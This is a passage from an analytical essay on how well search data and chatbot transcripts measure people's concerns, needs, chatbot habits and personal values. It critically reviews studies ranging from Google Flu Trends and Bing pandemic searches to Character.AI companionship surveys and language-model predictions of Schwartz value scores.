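The searches were still useful for estimating flu. Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, corrected the old estimates using official figures from the previous three weeks. This cut the error by 44% overall and by 80% in 2012/13, and the corrected estimates were more accurate than the incomplete official figures available at the time. But the correction needs regular reports from doctors, and researchers who use searches to track what people value have nothing similar.

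### Which issues are on people's minds?

The nearest equivalent for public opinion is a regular poll. For decades, Gallup has asked Americans, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" Mellon (2014), in *Internet search data and issue salience*, compared the answers with weekly Google searches. He found that searches could measure the salience of four issues, or how much they were on people's minds, in the United States: fuel prices, the economy, immigration and terrorism. He then produced weekly measures for 2004 to 2010. Searches measured the salience of other issues less well.

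This is good evidence that search data can reflect the concerns of the general public, not just a few keen searchers. The result is also useful because polls are expensive and, in many countries, rare. But it covers only four issues in one country. Bauckhage and Kersting describe it more broadly, as showing that searches accurately track public opinion on the political and economic issues that polls cover. A researcher who wants to track concern about housing in Brazil would have to repeat the comparison there. Mellon likened untested search data to a pile of surveys with no record of who was sampled or how the answers were weighted.

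Even when the comparison succeeds, it shows only that people are paying attention to an issue. Suppose that 1,000 people in a city search for "deportation" one week, 600 because they are afraid of it and 400 because they want more of it. If a raid makes the news and both groups double, search volume doubles without any change in opinion. If 200 people then change sides and everyone keeps searching, search volume stays the same even though opinion has shifted.

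Researchers can sometimes work out which group is behind a rise. *Using Google Trends to Measure Issue Salience for Hard-to-Survey Populations* treats searches about deportation as a sign of immigrants' fears, and finds that these searches increased in response to a strict Arizona immigration law and to the policies considered after Donald Trump's election. This reading is plausible because immigrants had the most reason to look up the new rules. But it relies on the researchers' knowledge of the events and the people affected, since supporters of the Arizona law could have typed the same words. A slur, like the one Stephens-Davidowitz counted, suggests the searcher's attitude more strongly, but few political terms do so as clearly.

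Google similarly warns that Google Trends is not a scientific poll, and that a spike means only that many people searched for a topic for some unknown reason, not that the topic is "popular" or "winning".

Gallup's question has a related limit. It is about problems, so people tend to name whatever has gone wrong. Someone who has always had clean water can care deeply about it and never mention it to Gallup or search for it on Google.

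### Needs during the pandemic

Suh, Horvitz and colleagues (2020), in *Population-Scale Study of Human Needs During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, tried to measure something closer to what people want. They took more than 35 billion searches on Bing, Microsoft's search engine, from the first seven months of 2019 and 2020, and sorted them using the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs. They used five broad categories:

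- physiological needs, such as food and health
- safety, including money, work and housing
- love and belonging
- cognitive needs, such as learning
- self-actualisation, which covers hobbies, life goals and weddings, among other things

The researchers divided these needs into 79 subcategories and wrote rules for each. Some rules matched patterns of words in the query, some matched the website the person clicked on, and some required both. A search for "bandages" counted as a physiological need if the person then clicked on a shop such as Amazon. "Online games with friends" counted as love and belonging. About 9.1% of searches matched at least one rule. The team compared a sample of the matches with labels from paid online workers and, after correcting the workers' clear mistakes, found that 97.2% of the matches were right.

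Some searches rise every spring, so the team subtracted the previous year's change:

C = log₂(share after ÷ share before, in 2020) − log₂(share after ÷ share before, in 2019)

If searches for a need quadrupled in the spring of 2020 but had also doubled in the spring of 2019, C would be 2 − 1 = 1, meaning that searches doubled relative to their usual seasonal pattern.

At the peak in March 2020, searches that led to a shop selling toilet paper were about 128 times their usual level. Searches about economic stimulus payments later reached more than 280 times their usual level. At their lowest points, searches that led to wedding purchases were down 70%, those about life goals 57%, and those about jobs 47%. According to the paper's abstract, basic needs rose while "higher-level aspirations declined". But in the full results, both higher categories, cognitive needs and self-actualisation, rose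 overall, the second by a steady 23% or so, because people stuck at home looked up recipes and games.

The team also checked whether Bing's users were unusual. They compared each postal district's rate of Bing use with eight features of its residents, such as income, age and race. The strongest correlation, with home ownership, was only −0.058. They also compared trends on Bing and Google for a set of keywords and found a median correlation of 0.96. The lowest was 0.45, for "online dating".

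These results make it unlikely that the main findings are specific to Bing. But the first check compares districts, so it could miss differences between Bing users and their neighbours. The second shows that searches on the two engines rose and fell together, which they would do even if neither measured needs correctly.

A better test compares searches with what happened outside the search engine. Searches about unemployment tracked official claims for unemployment benefit almost exactly (correlation 0.996). Searches about domestic violence were much less reliable. They fell by about 37% early in the pandemic, when experts feared that violence was rising. Suh and colleagues suggest that victims may have been unable to look for help while confined with an abuser who monitored them. If so, the need may have been growing while the searches fell. The team notes that it measured the needs people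 expressed in searches, which may differ from the needs they had.

### Is a need a value?

Most of these changes were far too quick to be changes in values, which are lasting. Searches for toilet paper rose 128-fold in March 2020 because shops were running out. Couples who stopped looking at wedding dresses may still have cared about marriage, since many couldn't hold a wedding.

Needs and values are related. People who value their family's safety will look for masks when a virus spreads. But they search because something they care about is under threat or out of reach, and when it is secure they may not search at all. Ana, who values time with her children, probably searches for ways to get more of it in the weeks when she has least. If we ranked values by search counts, a value could therefore come out lowest among the people who live by it most successfully.

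The categories also leave out much of what people mean by values. Suh and colleagues dropped esteem, beauty and transcendence (roughly, devotion to something beyond oneself) from Maslow's longer list of needs because they were hard to detect from behaviour alone. A sense of honour or religious duty may shape a person's whole life without producing many distinctive searches.

Surges in searches are an even worse guide to values. Urman and colleagues collected Google's lists of trending searches in 125 countries for just over a year. The median surge lasted 3.3 hours. In most of the 20 countries they examined closely, sport made up 50–80% of the top trends, while politics had a modest share. In Ukraine, people searched for air raid alerts and power cuts. These surges don't show that Ukrainians value electricity more than other people do, or that Americans care more about football than about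 democracy.

Long-term differences between places are more promising, because brief shortages and news stories matter less over several years. For example, Stephens-Davidowitz found that states with more searches for "God" have more believers, but he could establish that only by comparing the searches with a survey.

### When questions move to chatbots

People now ask chatbots many questions they would once have typed into a search engine. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that ChatGPT's search volume had reached a fifth of Google's, counting only requests that triggered a web search. The figure comes from *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026), which tracked the desktop browsing of 45,386 US households from October 2024 to July 2025. It compared households that had started using ChatGPT with others that would start later. In the first weeks, the new users made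 slightly more searches on Google, Bing and Yahoo. But 20 to 30 weeks after starting, they made about 39% fewer than before.

This may help reconcile two earlier studies they cite, one of which found a decline in searches after people took up chatbots and the other a brief rise. But households chose when to start using chatbots, and someone who signed up in the middle of a big project might have searched less once it was over anyway.

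Shi and colleagues therefore studied a change that users didn't choose. On 5 February 2025, OpenAI let people without an account use ChatGPT to search the web. Households that already used ChatGPT without an account showed no detectable overall change in ordinary searches, compared with households that had used Google's Gemini. But those that had searched little beforehand cut their searches by 35.8%. Before the change, these lighter searchers had gone more often to online tools and brand websites, and a chatbot can answer questions about a product. Heavier searchers had gone more often to pornography and social media, and a chatbot can't replace a visit to a social network.

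If people move some kinds of questions from search engines to chatbots faster than others, the Google Trends index will change even if their interests don't. Suppose that out of every 1,000 searches, 10 are for resignation letters and 50 are for a video site. Their interests stay the same, but people move 400 of these searches to chatbots, including 6 of the 10 for resignation letters and none of those for the video site. The share for resignation letters falls from 1% to 0.67%, so its index drops from 100 to 67. The share for the video site rises from 5% to 8.3%, so its index climbs from 60 to 100.

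Clicks are becoming scarcer. Shi and colleagues found that people visited an outside website in 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions, compared with 31.1% of Google queries. The Bing study relied on clicks to distinguish people buying bandages from people reading about them. Chatbot logs would often lack those clicks, though the conversation might show what the person was doing.

Chatbots and other AI tools also run searches of their own. Google says that Google Trends excludes the searches its AI Mode and AI Overviews make internally, so these shouldn't inflate the index. But the index still doesn't count the questions that people now ask elsewhere.

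Mellon's comparison with Gallup ended in 2010, twelve years before ChatGPT appeared. Searches about the economy or immigration may still track answers to Gallup's polls, but researchers would have to run the comparison again to know, and keep repeating it because the mix of questions people type into search engines is still changing.

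## Do people's accounts of their chatbot use match their transcripts and later actions?

The best-known findings on what people ask chatbots seem to conflict. In *How People Are Really Using Gen AI*, Zao-Sanders (2025) ranked therapy and companionship first among the top 100 uses of generative AI. They were also first in a new edition of the list, which *Harvard Business Review* published in June 2026. But when Chatterji and colleagues sorted ChatGPT messages by topic, only 1.9% were about relationships and personal reflection.

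The two studies disagree mostly because they counted different things. Studies that compare the same people's answers with their transcripts suggest that how people talk about chatbots can also differ from how they use them.

### Forum posts and messages

Zao-Sanders used what people had written publicly about their use of AI, in articles and on forums such as Reddit and Quora. He read the posts himself and tallied the relevant ones by category. The final ranking also reflects expert judgments of how useful each use seemed and how much impact it had, so it doesn't depend only on how many people mentioned a use.

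Chatterji and colleagues analyzed messages from about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Here's What People Actually Do With ChatGPT*. A language model assigned each message to one of 24 topics, using up to ten earlier messages for context. Chatterji and colleagues checked these labels against human judgments on only 149 WildChat conversations, and the human judges often disagreed with each other.

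Forum posts overrepresent experiences that people feel strongly about. Someone whose chatbot talked them through a divorce is probably more likely to write about it than someone who got help with a cover letter. Zao-Sanders (2025), in *Making Sense of Research on How People Use AI*, counts this as a strength of his method. He points to cases of psychosis linked to AI, which were rare but profoundly harmful, and notes that some of those affected described them on forums. He also argues that people are franker under an alias. Both points are reasonable, but they support using posts to learn what matters to some users more than to estimate how common a use is.

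His main reply to the 1.9% figure is that the conflict is smaller than it looks. Therapy and companionship came first in his list with only about 4% of the data because he had divided the rest among more than 100 categories. At least 20 of his top 100 uses are about writing. If each of those accounted for 1% of the posts, writing would make up 20% of the data, but every writing use would still rank below therapy and companionship. Chatterji and colleagues treat writing as one of a few broad groups, so it comes near the top of their results.

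The topics also overlap, which could hide personal conversations. The classifier may count a request for help wording a message to an estranged sister as writing, and a question about how to sleep during a divorce as health. When OpenAI sorted ChatGPT messages by intent instead, it put 11% under "expressing", a category that usually involves personal reflection, exploration and play. Much of that 11% would not count as therapy, but the measured share of personal use can change a lot when researchers give the classifier different categories.

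### Messages, conversations and people

Many readers took the 1.9% as proof that few people confide in chatbots. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT* lists "AI is becoming our therapist and companion" as a myth that the study refutes. But a share of messages, like a count of searches, can't show how many people do something. (It is also a share of a huge total. At 2.5 billion messages a day, 1.9% is about 48 million.)

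Suppose that every message has the same chance *p* of being personal, whatever else its sender has written. Then the chance that someone who sends *n* messages sends at least one personal message is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each message has an independent 1.9% chance of being about relationships or feelings, the chance that someone who sends 50 messages has sent at least one like this is 1 − 0.981⁵⁰, or about 62%. For someone who sends 10 messages it is 17%, and for someone who sends 200 it is 98%. So 1.9% of messages could mean that most regular users have at some point asked ChatGPT about their relationships or feelings.

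But the assumption is false, because personal messages come in clusters. Someone who writes about a break-up is likely to send several more messages about it in the same conversation, while some people never raise such things. Suppose 100 people send 50 messages each, and 95 of the 5,000 messages (1.9%) are personal. The share of users who confide in ChatGPT is 2% if two people sent all 95, and 95% if 95 people sent one each. Only records that link messages to their senders can show which is closer to the truth.

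Message counts also give the most weight to people who send the most messages. A programmer who sends 1,000 messages about code counts as much as 20 people who send 50 each.

Anthropic filtered a million Claude conversations from March and April 2026 for unique users, leaving about 639,000, and found that roughly 6% sought personal guidance. The filter stops heavy users from dominating the result. The share of people who ever ask Claude for guidance must be higher than 6%, since someone who did so only in a conversation that wasn't counted would be missed.

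The Claude and ChatGPT studies also counted different things, so their figures don't show that people confide in Claude three times as often as in ChatGPT. Anthropic counted conversations in which people asked what they should do in their own lives, including about money, health and work, and left out requests for facts or general opinions. Only 12% of those conversations, or about 0.7% of all the conversations it examined, were about relationships. Someone who described a bad day without asking what to do wouldn't fit Anthropic's definition, but might well count as personal reflection in the ChatGPT study.

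### Friends, lovers and fictional characters

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, could compare individuals' accounts of their chatbot use with their chats. They surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, a service where people talk to chatbots with invented personalities, such as romantic partners, therapists and characters from fiction. Of these, 237 also donated chats, 464,687 messages in all. The researchers measured companionship in three ways:

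| Evidence | How they identified companionship | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Main reason for using chatbots | Participants chose one of four options | 11.8% of 1,131 |
| Description of their relationship with their most-used chatbot | GPT-4o looked for terms such as "friend" or "partner" | 51.0% of 1,131 |
| Donated chats | One model summarised each session and GPT-4o classified the summary | 92.9% of 237 had at least one |

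The same person could give all three results in the last column without contradicting themselves, so the column doesn't necessarily show that people deny wanting company but reveal it in their descriptions and chats. A man who uses Character.AI mainly for adventure stories can truthfully choose "entertainment", call his favourite character a friend, and have had one conversation about being lonely. The survey question allowed only one answer, while a description could count towards several uses, and 41.4% of them did.

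Donors also needed only one chat session about companionship to count toward the 92.9%. They shared about 20 sessions each on average. If every donor had shared exactly 20, and each session had an independent 12% chance of being about companionship, about 92% of donors would have had at least one. So the 92.9% could have arisen even if companionship had been a minor use for everyone.

It was probably more than that, since the researchers found emotional and social support in 80.3% of the donated sessions. But their figures are inconsistent. They also report that 47.8% of donors who had not named companionship as their main use had at least one such conversation. Only about 133 people in the whole survey had named it. Even if all 133 had donated chats and had such conversations, adding 47.8% of the other 104 donors would give 77%, well short of 92.9%. At least one of the two percentages must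 be wrong or use a different definition. The 80.3% suggests that the 92.9% is closer to correct.

The meaning of the chats is harder to establish. Zhang and colleagues found romantic or intimate role-play in 68.0% of sessions and dark or risky role-play in 30.7%. A user who tells a vampire prince that she can't live without him may be lonely or may be writing a story. The researchers acknowledge that some of what looks like companionship is part of a story, but their checks can't show how much. Three people reviewed the model's labels and agreed with them 93% of the time on average. They were judging whether the labels matched the text, and had no way of knowing whether the user meant it.

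Some messages are hard to read as play. One user wrote that foster parents had called them "bad" and asked whether the chatbot could become a "pretend parent". This could be a character's backstory, though it would be an odd thing for most people to invent.

The survey offers indirect evidence that people who used chatbots for companionship weren't only playing. Among people who used chatbots equally intensively, those who used them more for companionship reported lower well-being on all three measures. This pattern in the chats would be less expected if romantic scenes were only fiction. But the study measured people only once, so it can't rule out that unhappy people turned to chatbots for company. They may also have enjoyed romantic fiction more.

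The choice of measure can also change a study's conclusions. People with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to name companionship as their main use, which fits the idea that people use chatbots to make up for a lack of company. But the share of companionship sessions in people's chats showed no such link. With only 237 donors, the study could have missed a modest link. Donors also chose which conversations to share, so they may have withheld the most intimate ones or picked those they thought the researchers would find interesting.

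### How well do people know their own habits?

In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) tested the assumption that users know what they mainly use a chatbot for. They studied 52 Americans who used ChatGPT or Claude for personal matters and were willing to donate their histories. These histories contained 140,834 messages sent between December 2022 and August 2026.

The researchers wanted to know how much people let a chatbot think for them on personal questions with no correct answer. They distinguished four pairs of chatbot roles. Each pair has an "oracle" role, in which the chatbot supplies the judgment, and a matching role, in which it helps the user reach one.

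| Task | Oracle role | Matching role |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding people | Explain why someone acts as they do | Suggest several possible explanations |
| Judging right and wrong | Give a verdict | Provide information for a judgment |
| Choosing what to do | Decide for the user | Help think through the options |
| Writing to others | Write the text | Edit the user's own text |

Before uploading anything, participants said which of these roles they had used AI for in the past six months and ranked them by frequency. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro then labelled their messages. About 22% fitted one of the roles. The researchers left out the rest, which were mostly things like factual questions, coding and fiction.

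Only 12 of the 52 participants correctly named their most frequent role, compared with the six or seven expected if they had picked one of the eight at random. They mostly erred by understating the oracle roles. Deciding for the user was the most common role in the messages but came third in participants' own rankings. Providing information for a judgment was second to last in the messages, yet participants ranked it second. When an oracle role was among someone's three most frequent, they had left it out or ranked it near the bottom in 49% of cases, compared with 19% for the matching roles. The results were the same when the researchers used only the last six months of messages, the period the survey had asked about.

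### Whose mistake was it?

The classifier may have made some of these mistakes. Two of the researchers independently labelled 219 messages, and each agreed with the classifier on a little under three quarters of them. They agreed with each other about as often, so many messages have no obvious label. The classifier did worst on requests to explain someone's behaviour. Of 30 messages it labelled that way, one researcher agreed on 9 and the other on 14. It seems to have labelled messages by topic. For example, it labelled a question about whether a relationship would get better as a request for an explanation, but both researchers thought the user wanted a verdict.

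Errors like these can easily change which role comes first. Suppose a woman sends 100 personal messages, and the model labels 40 as requests to explain people and 35 as requests to decide for her. If half of the 40 are really requests to decide for her, then that is her most common request, and the test would wrongly count her as mistaken if she had said so.

The classifier was better at identifying oracle requests of any kind. When it labelled a message as one, each researcher agreed 78% of the time. It found slightly too many, 120 in the test sample compared with the researchers' 108 and 106, but that excess is unlikely to explain the gap between 49% and 19%.

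Cheng and colleagues warn that participants may have understood the roles differently from how the classifier applied them, and the wording supports this concern. One survey option was that AI would "help me get more information to make a judgment", which someone who had looked up mortgage rates could reasonably choose. But the classifier was meant to leave out factual questions, and it counted this role only when the user asked for considerations or points of view on a personal matter. This difference alone could explain why the role came second in the survey and second to last in the messages. The researchers also count "Make a plan for what I should do this evening" as asking the chatbot to decide, though many people who type that would say they had asked for ideas.

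The study gives fairly good evidence that people underestimate how often they ask for a verdict or a decision, but much weaker evidence about any particular role. It doesn't show that 40 of the 52 people were wrong about themselves.

### Seeing the results

After the analysis, each participant saw a report with charts of their own use and examples from their messages. In their written comments, 51 of the 52 treated the report as accurate, and 35 expressed surprise. One wrote, "I knew I used it a lot, but not 66% of the time!" Another said they felt "a little gross".

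Their acceptance only modestly supports the labels. People who have just misjudged their own habits are poorly placed to check a chart that summarises thousands of messages, though the examples would have helped them notice large errors. The charts also used an unflattering description of oracle requests, "tell me what to think or do", so some of the discomfort may have come from the wording rather than the habit.

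The reactions are more useful as evidence of what people endorse. When asked how their use compared with their ideal, 25 people said it was about right, 23 said it was too much and 4 said it was too little. On personal questions, 6 leaned towards having an AI tell them what to do, 22 leaned towards help in reaching their own conclusions and 24 wanted an equal balance. When they described a change they would like to make, 19 said they would rely less on AI for answers, 7 wanted to use AI more and 6 planned no change.

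A developer who looked only at the transcripts would see people repeatedly asking for decisions, and might conclude that they wanted a more decisive chatbot. On reflection, many of the same people wanted something else. Their reflective answers may also be incomplete. One participant said that they tended to let AI decide when they were stressed, and wanted to work things out for themselves when life returned to normal, so both wishes may be real at different times. Cheng and colleagues didn't follow the participants to see whether they changed their habits.

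In the donated histories, the trend in oracle requests also depends on the denominator. Among each person's personal messages, the odds that a message was an oracle request grew by 40% a year, which would take someone from 50% to 58% in one year. As a share of everything people sent, oracle requests showed no clear change. Total use was doubling each year, and people were asking the chatbot less often to write personal messages for them. The number of oracle requests per person more than doubled each year.

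### Purchases after a chatbot's advice

Transcripts are even less informative about what people do after a chat. Shopping should be an easy case because a purchase is a definite event. In July 2026, Semrush and Exploding Topics surveyed 2,338 US adults. Among those who used AI at least occasionally, 57.5% said they had bought something because a chatbot recommended it, and the same share said they had decided against a purchase because of what a chatbot told them.

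Tannenbaum looked for such decisions in chat logs in *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations* (2026). He started with 317 conversations from the database of his company, Aiso, which helps brands become more visible in chatbots' answers. After he removed irrelevant conversations and a duplicate, 67 remained in which someone wanted help buying or booking something, most often a place to stay. The chatbot suggested options or places to buy in 52 of them. No user in those 52 then said that they had bought anything, were going to, or had given up on the purchase.

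Most users had no reason to tell the chatbot whether they had bought something. Someone who gets the name of a hotel near the opera house, for example, doesn't need to return and say that they booked it. In 49 of the 67 cases, the user sent no further message about the purchase. In the other 18, users asked about things like prices and cancellation terms, or wanted more options. One turned down the suggested accommodation as too expensive and too far away, but didn't say whether they were still looking.

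The survey and the audit may look incompatible, with 57.5% in one and zero in the other. But the survey asked whether people had *ever* bought something on a chatbot's advice, and as with personal messages, a rare event becomes likely over enough occasions. Tannenbaum gives the same formula as before, with *q* as the chance of a purchase in each shopping conversation and *m* as the number of conversations:

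1 − (1 − q)ᵐ

If everyone had had 20 shopping conversations, a *q* of about 4% would produce the survey's 57.5%. With five conversations each, *q* would have to be about 16%. If *q* were 4% and every buyer who continued the conversation reported the purchase, there would still be nearly an even chance of seeing no purchase among 18 conversations. The audit is therefore very weak evidence against the survey.

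Tannenbaum's analysis can't confirm the survey either. His sample is small, and his company had selected the conversations for their business interest. A single AI assistant labelled them, and no human independently checked the labels. He says that his zeros count recorded statements and are not sales rates. The survey relied on people remembering why they bought something, perhaps months earlier, and someone who already wanted a particular pair of headphones might credit the chatbot that approved of them. Researchers would need to match conversations with receipts to find out how often a sale follows advice. They would also need to know what similar shoppers bought without the advice to find out how often it caused the sale.

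### Following personal advice

There is better evidence about advice on health, careers and relationships. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with a representative sample of 2,302 people in the UK. Of the participants who discussed one of these subjects with OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes, 75% later reported following its advice. According to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*, the researchers asked people right after the conversation whether they intended to follow the advice, and two weeks later whether they had. For serious problems and high-stakes recommendations, 60% said they had.

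This study is better evidence of what people did than any transcript, because the researchers later asked them. But it still relied on people's own accounts. Someone who has told a researcher that they intend to exercise more may be reluctant to admit two weeks later that they didn't. The participants had also agreed to talk to a chatbot for 20 minutes for a study, so they may have taken its advice more seriously than someone who types a question on the bus.

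The 75% also doesn't measure how many people acted differently because of the advice. Suppose a chatbot advises 100 people to speak to their manager about their workload, and 75 do. If 60 of those 75 would have done so anyway, the advice changed what 15 people did. Chatbots often recommend sensible things that people were already considering, so the share who followed the advice could be much larger than the share who acted because of it.

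The trial's random assignment does provide a fair comparison for well-being. Luettgau and colleagues found no significant long-term difference between people who received advice and people who had a casual conversation with the chatbot. The advice may have been too minor to matter, people may have followed it less than they said, or the advice may have been no better than what they would have done by themselves.

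People don't always follow a chatbot's moral advice. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes an experiment in which Landes and colleagues varied how well an AI system justified its moral advice. Few people adopted the advice when the reasons were bad. So a transcript of someone asking for and receiving advice is weak evidence that they acted on it.

In Anthropic's sample, 22% of people seeking guidance mentioned that they had also turned to family, friends, professionals or other online sources. If one of them then leaves a job, the chatbot may have persuaded them, or it may only have agreed with advice they got elsewhere. Anthropic says it can't tell from transcripts whether Claude changed anyone's mind, or whom people would have asked instead.

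Cheng and colleagues propose asking people to go through a sample of their own messages and say what they had wanted and what happened next. Users could then explain which messages were role-play and what their ambiguous requests meant. Their answers would still rely on memory, so researchers would need to check some against receipts, medical files or employment records. Researchers would also have to wait long enough to see what people did. Two weeks after Ana asked the chatbot whether to quit, she was still working at the hospital and had recently said in its staff survey that she was unlikely to leave.

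## Can a person's values be inferred from their chats?

Ana's transcript might help show what she cares about, even though it doesn't show whether she went on to resign. In three paragraphs about her manager, she may have mentioned her children, her pay and how the manager treats junior staff. A language model that read a year of such conversations might be able to estimate how much she values family, security or fairness. Researchers need another measure of her values to check the estimate. Two recent studies took their measures from the work of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz.

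### Schwartz's theory and questionnaire

Schwartz (2022), in *Understanding values*, describes values as beliefs about desirable goals. These beliefs are tied to feelings and serve as standards for judging actions, people and events. His theory has ten values: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence (care for people close to you) and universalism (concern for everyone, and for nature). People differ mainly in how they rank them.

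Schwartz arranges the ten values in a circle. Neighbours such as tradition and conformity are compatible, while values on opposite sides tend to conflict. Self-direction and stimulation sit opposite security, conformity and tradition, and power and achievement sit opposite benevolence and universalism. If Ana leaves a permanent post for agency work, she gains independence but gives up some security. She can hardly pursue both in the same decision, though she can over a lifetime.

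Two parts of Schwartz's theory suggest that chats will be uneven evidence of a person's values. He says people are rarely conscious of how values affect their everyday decisions, and notice mostly when two values they cherish conflict. He also says a value influences what someone does only when the situation makes it relevant, and a conversation about a spreadsheet formula may involve hardly any of his ten values.

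A later version of the theory distinguishes 19 narrower values, and the revised Portrait Values Questionnaire has three statements for each, 57 in all. Each statement describes an imaginary person, for example "It is important to her to care for nature." Respondents say how much she resembles them, from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me). The score for a value is

score = average of its three answers − average of all 57 answers

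Suppose Ana's answers average 4.4 overall. She gives 6, 5 and 6 to the statements about caring for people close to her, so her score for that value is 5.67 − 4.4 = +1.27. For wealth she gives 3, 3 and 2, which makes −1.73. Subtracting the average corrects for people who tick high numbers throughout, so someone who ticked 6 for everything would score 0 on every value. The 19 scores always add up to zero, so they show how a person prioritises the values relative to each other, but not how strongly they feel about them overall. *Social Construction of the Value–Behavior Relation* notes that some researchers criticise this correction.

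In *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*, Schwartz and Cieciuch tested the questionnaire on 53,472 people and found that it measured 15 of the 19 values reliably in the vast majority of groups. Reliable here means that a person answers questions about the same value consistently. Those answers could still be consistently flattering, since saying you care for your family sounds better than saying you want to own expensive things, so when a questionnaire and a transcript disagree, either could be wrong.

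### A month of chats with "Day"

For *AI and My Values* (2026), Yun, Su and Wang recruited 20 people in their twenties through personal and professional contacts and paid them to text a chatbot called Day. On average, participants sent it 159 messages over 24 days. Day ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and was instructed to pose as a close friend with a body and opinions of its own, and to keep bringing up new topics. Before each session, another model read the earlier chats and planned the next one. In one version of the instructions, this model was directed to look for the person's core motivations, fears and values. The chats therefore probably contain much more about people's lives than an ordinary transcript of requests for help with emails and recipes.

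A language model then read each person's chats and answered the 57 statements on their behalf. It matched the person's answer exactly 30.1% of the time and came within one point 63.6% of the time. The rank correlation between the two sets of value scores was about 0.58, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

These figures are less impressive than they sound. If the person and the model both chose numbers at random, they would match exactly 17% of the time and be within one point 44% of the time. Real answers also cluster, which makes agreement more likely. If nearly everyone rates forming their own opinions 5 or 6, a model that always answers 5 will be within a point almost every time, even if it never reads the chats. And since the average ranking of values is similar in most societies, a model could get a fair correlation by guessing that ranking for everyone.

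Yun and colleagues also report a statistic that allows for some of this, called weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − (average squared gap between the person's answer and the model's) ÷ (the same average if the answers were paired at random)

A κ of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than giving each person somebody else's predictions. These are some of the results:

| Value | Exact match | Within one point | κ |
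|---|---|---|---|
| Humility | 28.6% | 58.7% | 0.48 |
| Achievement | 46.0% | 79.4% | 0.41 |
| Tradition | 19.0% | 54.0% | 0.15 |
| Face (protecting one's public image) | 19.0% | 50.8% | 0.07 |
| Self-direction in thought | 38.1% | 74.6% | 0.01 |

The model's predictions for self-direction in thought were usually close, but they barely distinguished people who valued it more from those who valued it less. Its predictions for humility missed more often but were the best at telling people apart. The average κ across all 19 values is about 0.25, though the figure for any single value is rough because there were so few participants. Participants' own three answers about self-direction in thought also barely agreed with each other, so no prediction could have matched them well.

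The model tended to overestimate how much people valued self-direction and underestimate how much they valued tradition and power. Yun and colleagues think this bias probably came from its training data. The chats may also contribute, because young people texting a friend often talk about their own plans and choices and seldom about their family's customs. Developers could correct the scores by a fixed amount if the bias comes from the training data, but would need different conversations if it comes from the chats. Either way, the error may well be largest for people who put tradition first, and the researchers suspect their sample included too few of them.

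### Being right and seeming right

Participants also judged how well a model could answer questions on their behalf. Four AI personas answered the same five questions. One question was about wealth, one was about community versus individual freedom, and three were questions the participant would ask a possible new friend. One persona drew on the participant's chats, another had only their 19 survey scores, a third had random values, and the last was meant to be the participant's opposite. Participants rated how much each answer was like them from 1 to 6, without knowing which persona had written it. The chat persona averaged 77%, the survey persona 73%, the random persona 51% and the opposite persona 35%, with a rating of 1 converted to 0% and 6 to 100%.

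A month of conversation produced an imitation only slightly better than one based on 19 numbers from a 20-minute survey. The gap between 77% and 73% is a fifth of a point on the original scale, which could easily be chance with 20 people. The chat persona could also copy people's phrasing and mention details of their lives. One participant said an answer felt personal because it mentioned national parks and her fear of heights. The rating didn't separate an answer's content from its style, so style may explain the chat persona's higher score. On the question about wealth, the survey persona scored slightly higher.

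In another blind comparison, participants saw two charts of their values, one based on the survey and one on the model's predictions. Fifteen chose the survey chart and five chose the model's. One of the five realised she had misread some of the survey questions. Another said that Koreans like her tend to pick answers in the middle. In cases like these, part of the disagreement between the charts came from how participants answered the survey.

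By the end of the study, 13 of the 20 participants believed that AI can understand human values. Yun and colleagues treat this as a finding about people's impressions, not about accuracy, and one of their cases shows why. A doctoral student had given 5 out of 6 to wanting his country to be secure and stable. The model gave it 2 and explained, in his voice, that he didn't really think about it. The subject had never come up in his chats, but when he read the explanation he said, "Wait, this one is really true."

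His agreement doesn't show whether he learned something about himself or was persuaded by a fluent paragraph to give up a view he held. The researchers could have asked him again some weeks later without showing him the explanation. The same doubt applies to Cheng and colleagues' participants, nearly all of whom accepted charts of their chatbot habits.

Other explanations were easier to reject. The model inferred that one man didn't care about being wealthy, partly because he had enjoyed a cheap kebab. It inferred with 95% confidence that a woman cared a great deal about never being shamed, because she had written that she existed as if embarrassed to exist. She had given the statement about never being shamed 3 out of 6, and said she didn't much mind what other people thought of her. Sometimes the model's score and the person's own score were both defensible. A historian who had given 5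 to caring for nature accepted the model's 2 as fair, since she cared about nature but did little for it.

### When a value never comes up

The student's case is an example of the general mistake of treating silence about a value as a sign that the person doesn't hold it. Suppose 100 people in a group of 200 value tradition highly and the other 100 don't. Over a month of chats about work and games, 10 of those who value tradition highly mention it, as do 5 of the others. Of the 185 who never mention it, 90 value it highly, or 49%. The figure for the whole group is 50%, so a researcher learns almost nothing from the silence.

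Suppose 200 people use a chatbot to plan weddings for a month, and half of them value tradition highly. Of those 100, 80 mention tradition, as do 20 of the others. Only 20 of the 100 people who never mention it value it highly. Silence about a value is evidence that a person doesn't hold it only to the extent that they would have mentioned it if they did. Most chatbot conversations are about whatever the user needs that day, so they give people no occasion to mention most of their values. A questionnaire avoids this problem by asking everyone the same questions, as Kirk and colleagues did when they surveyed people for PRISM.

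The system in *Value Faces* (Koo, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) distinguishes between opposing a value and not discussing it. It uses people's message histories with friends, family and colleagues, not with chatbots, and splits them at gaps of more than two hours. A language model then rates each stretch of conversation for Schwartz's ten values, from 1 (the person showed the opposite of the value) to 5 (the person strongly showed the value). If there is no evidence either way, the model answers "no data", and that stretch doesn't count towards the score. In early tests without this option, models gave falsely low ratings to values that people had not discussed.

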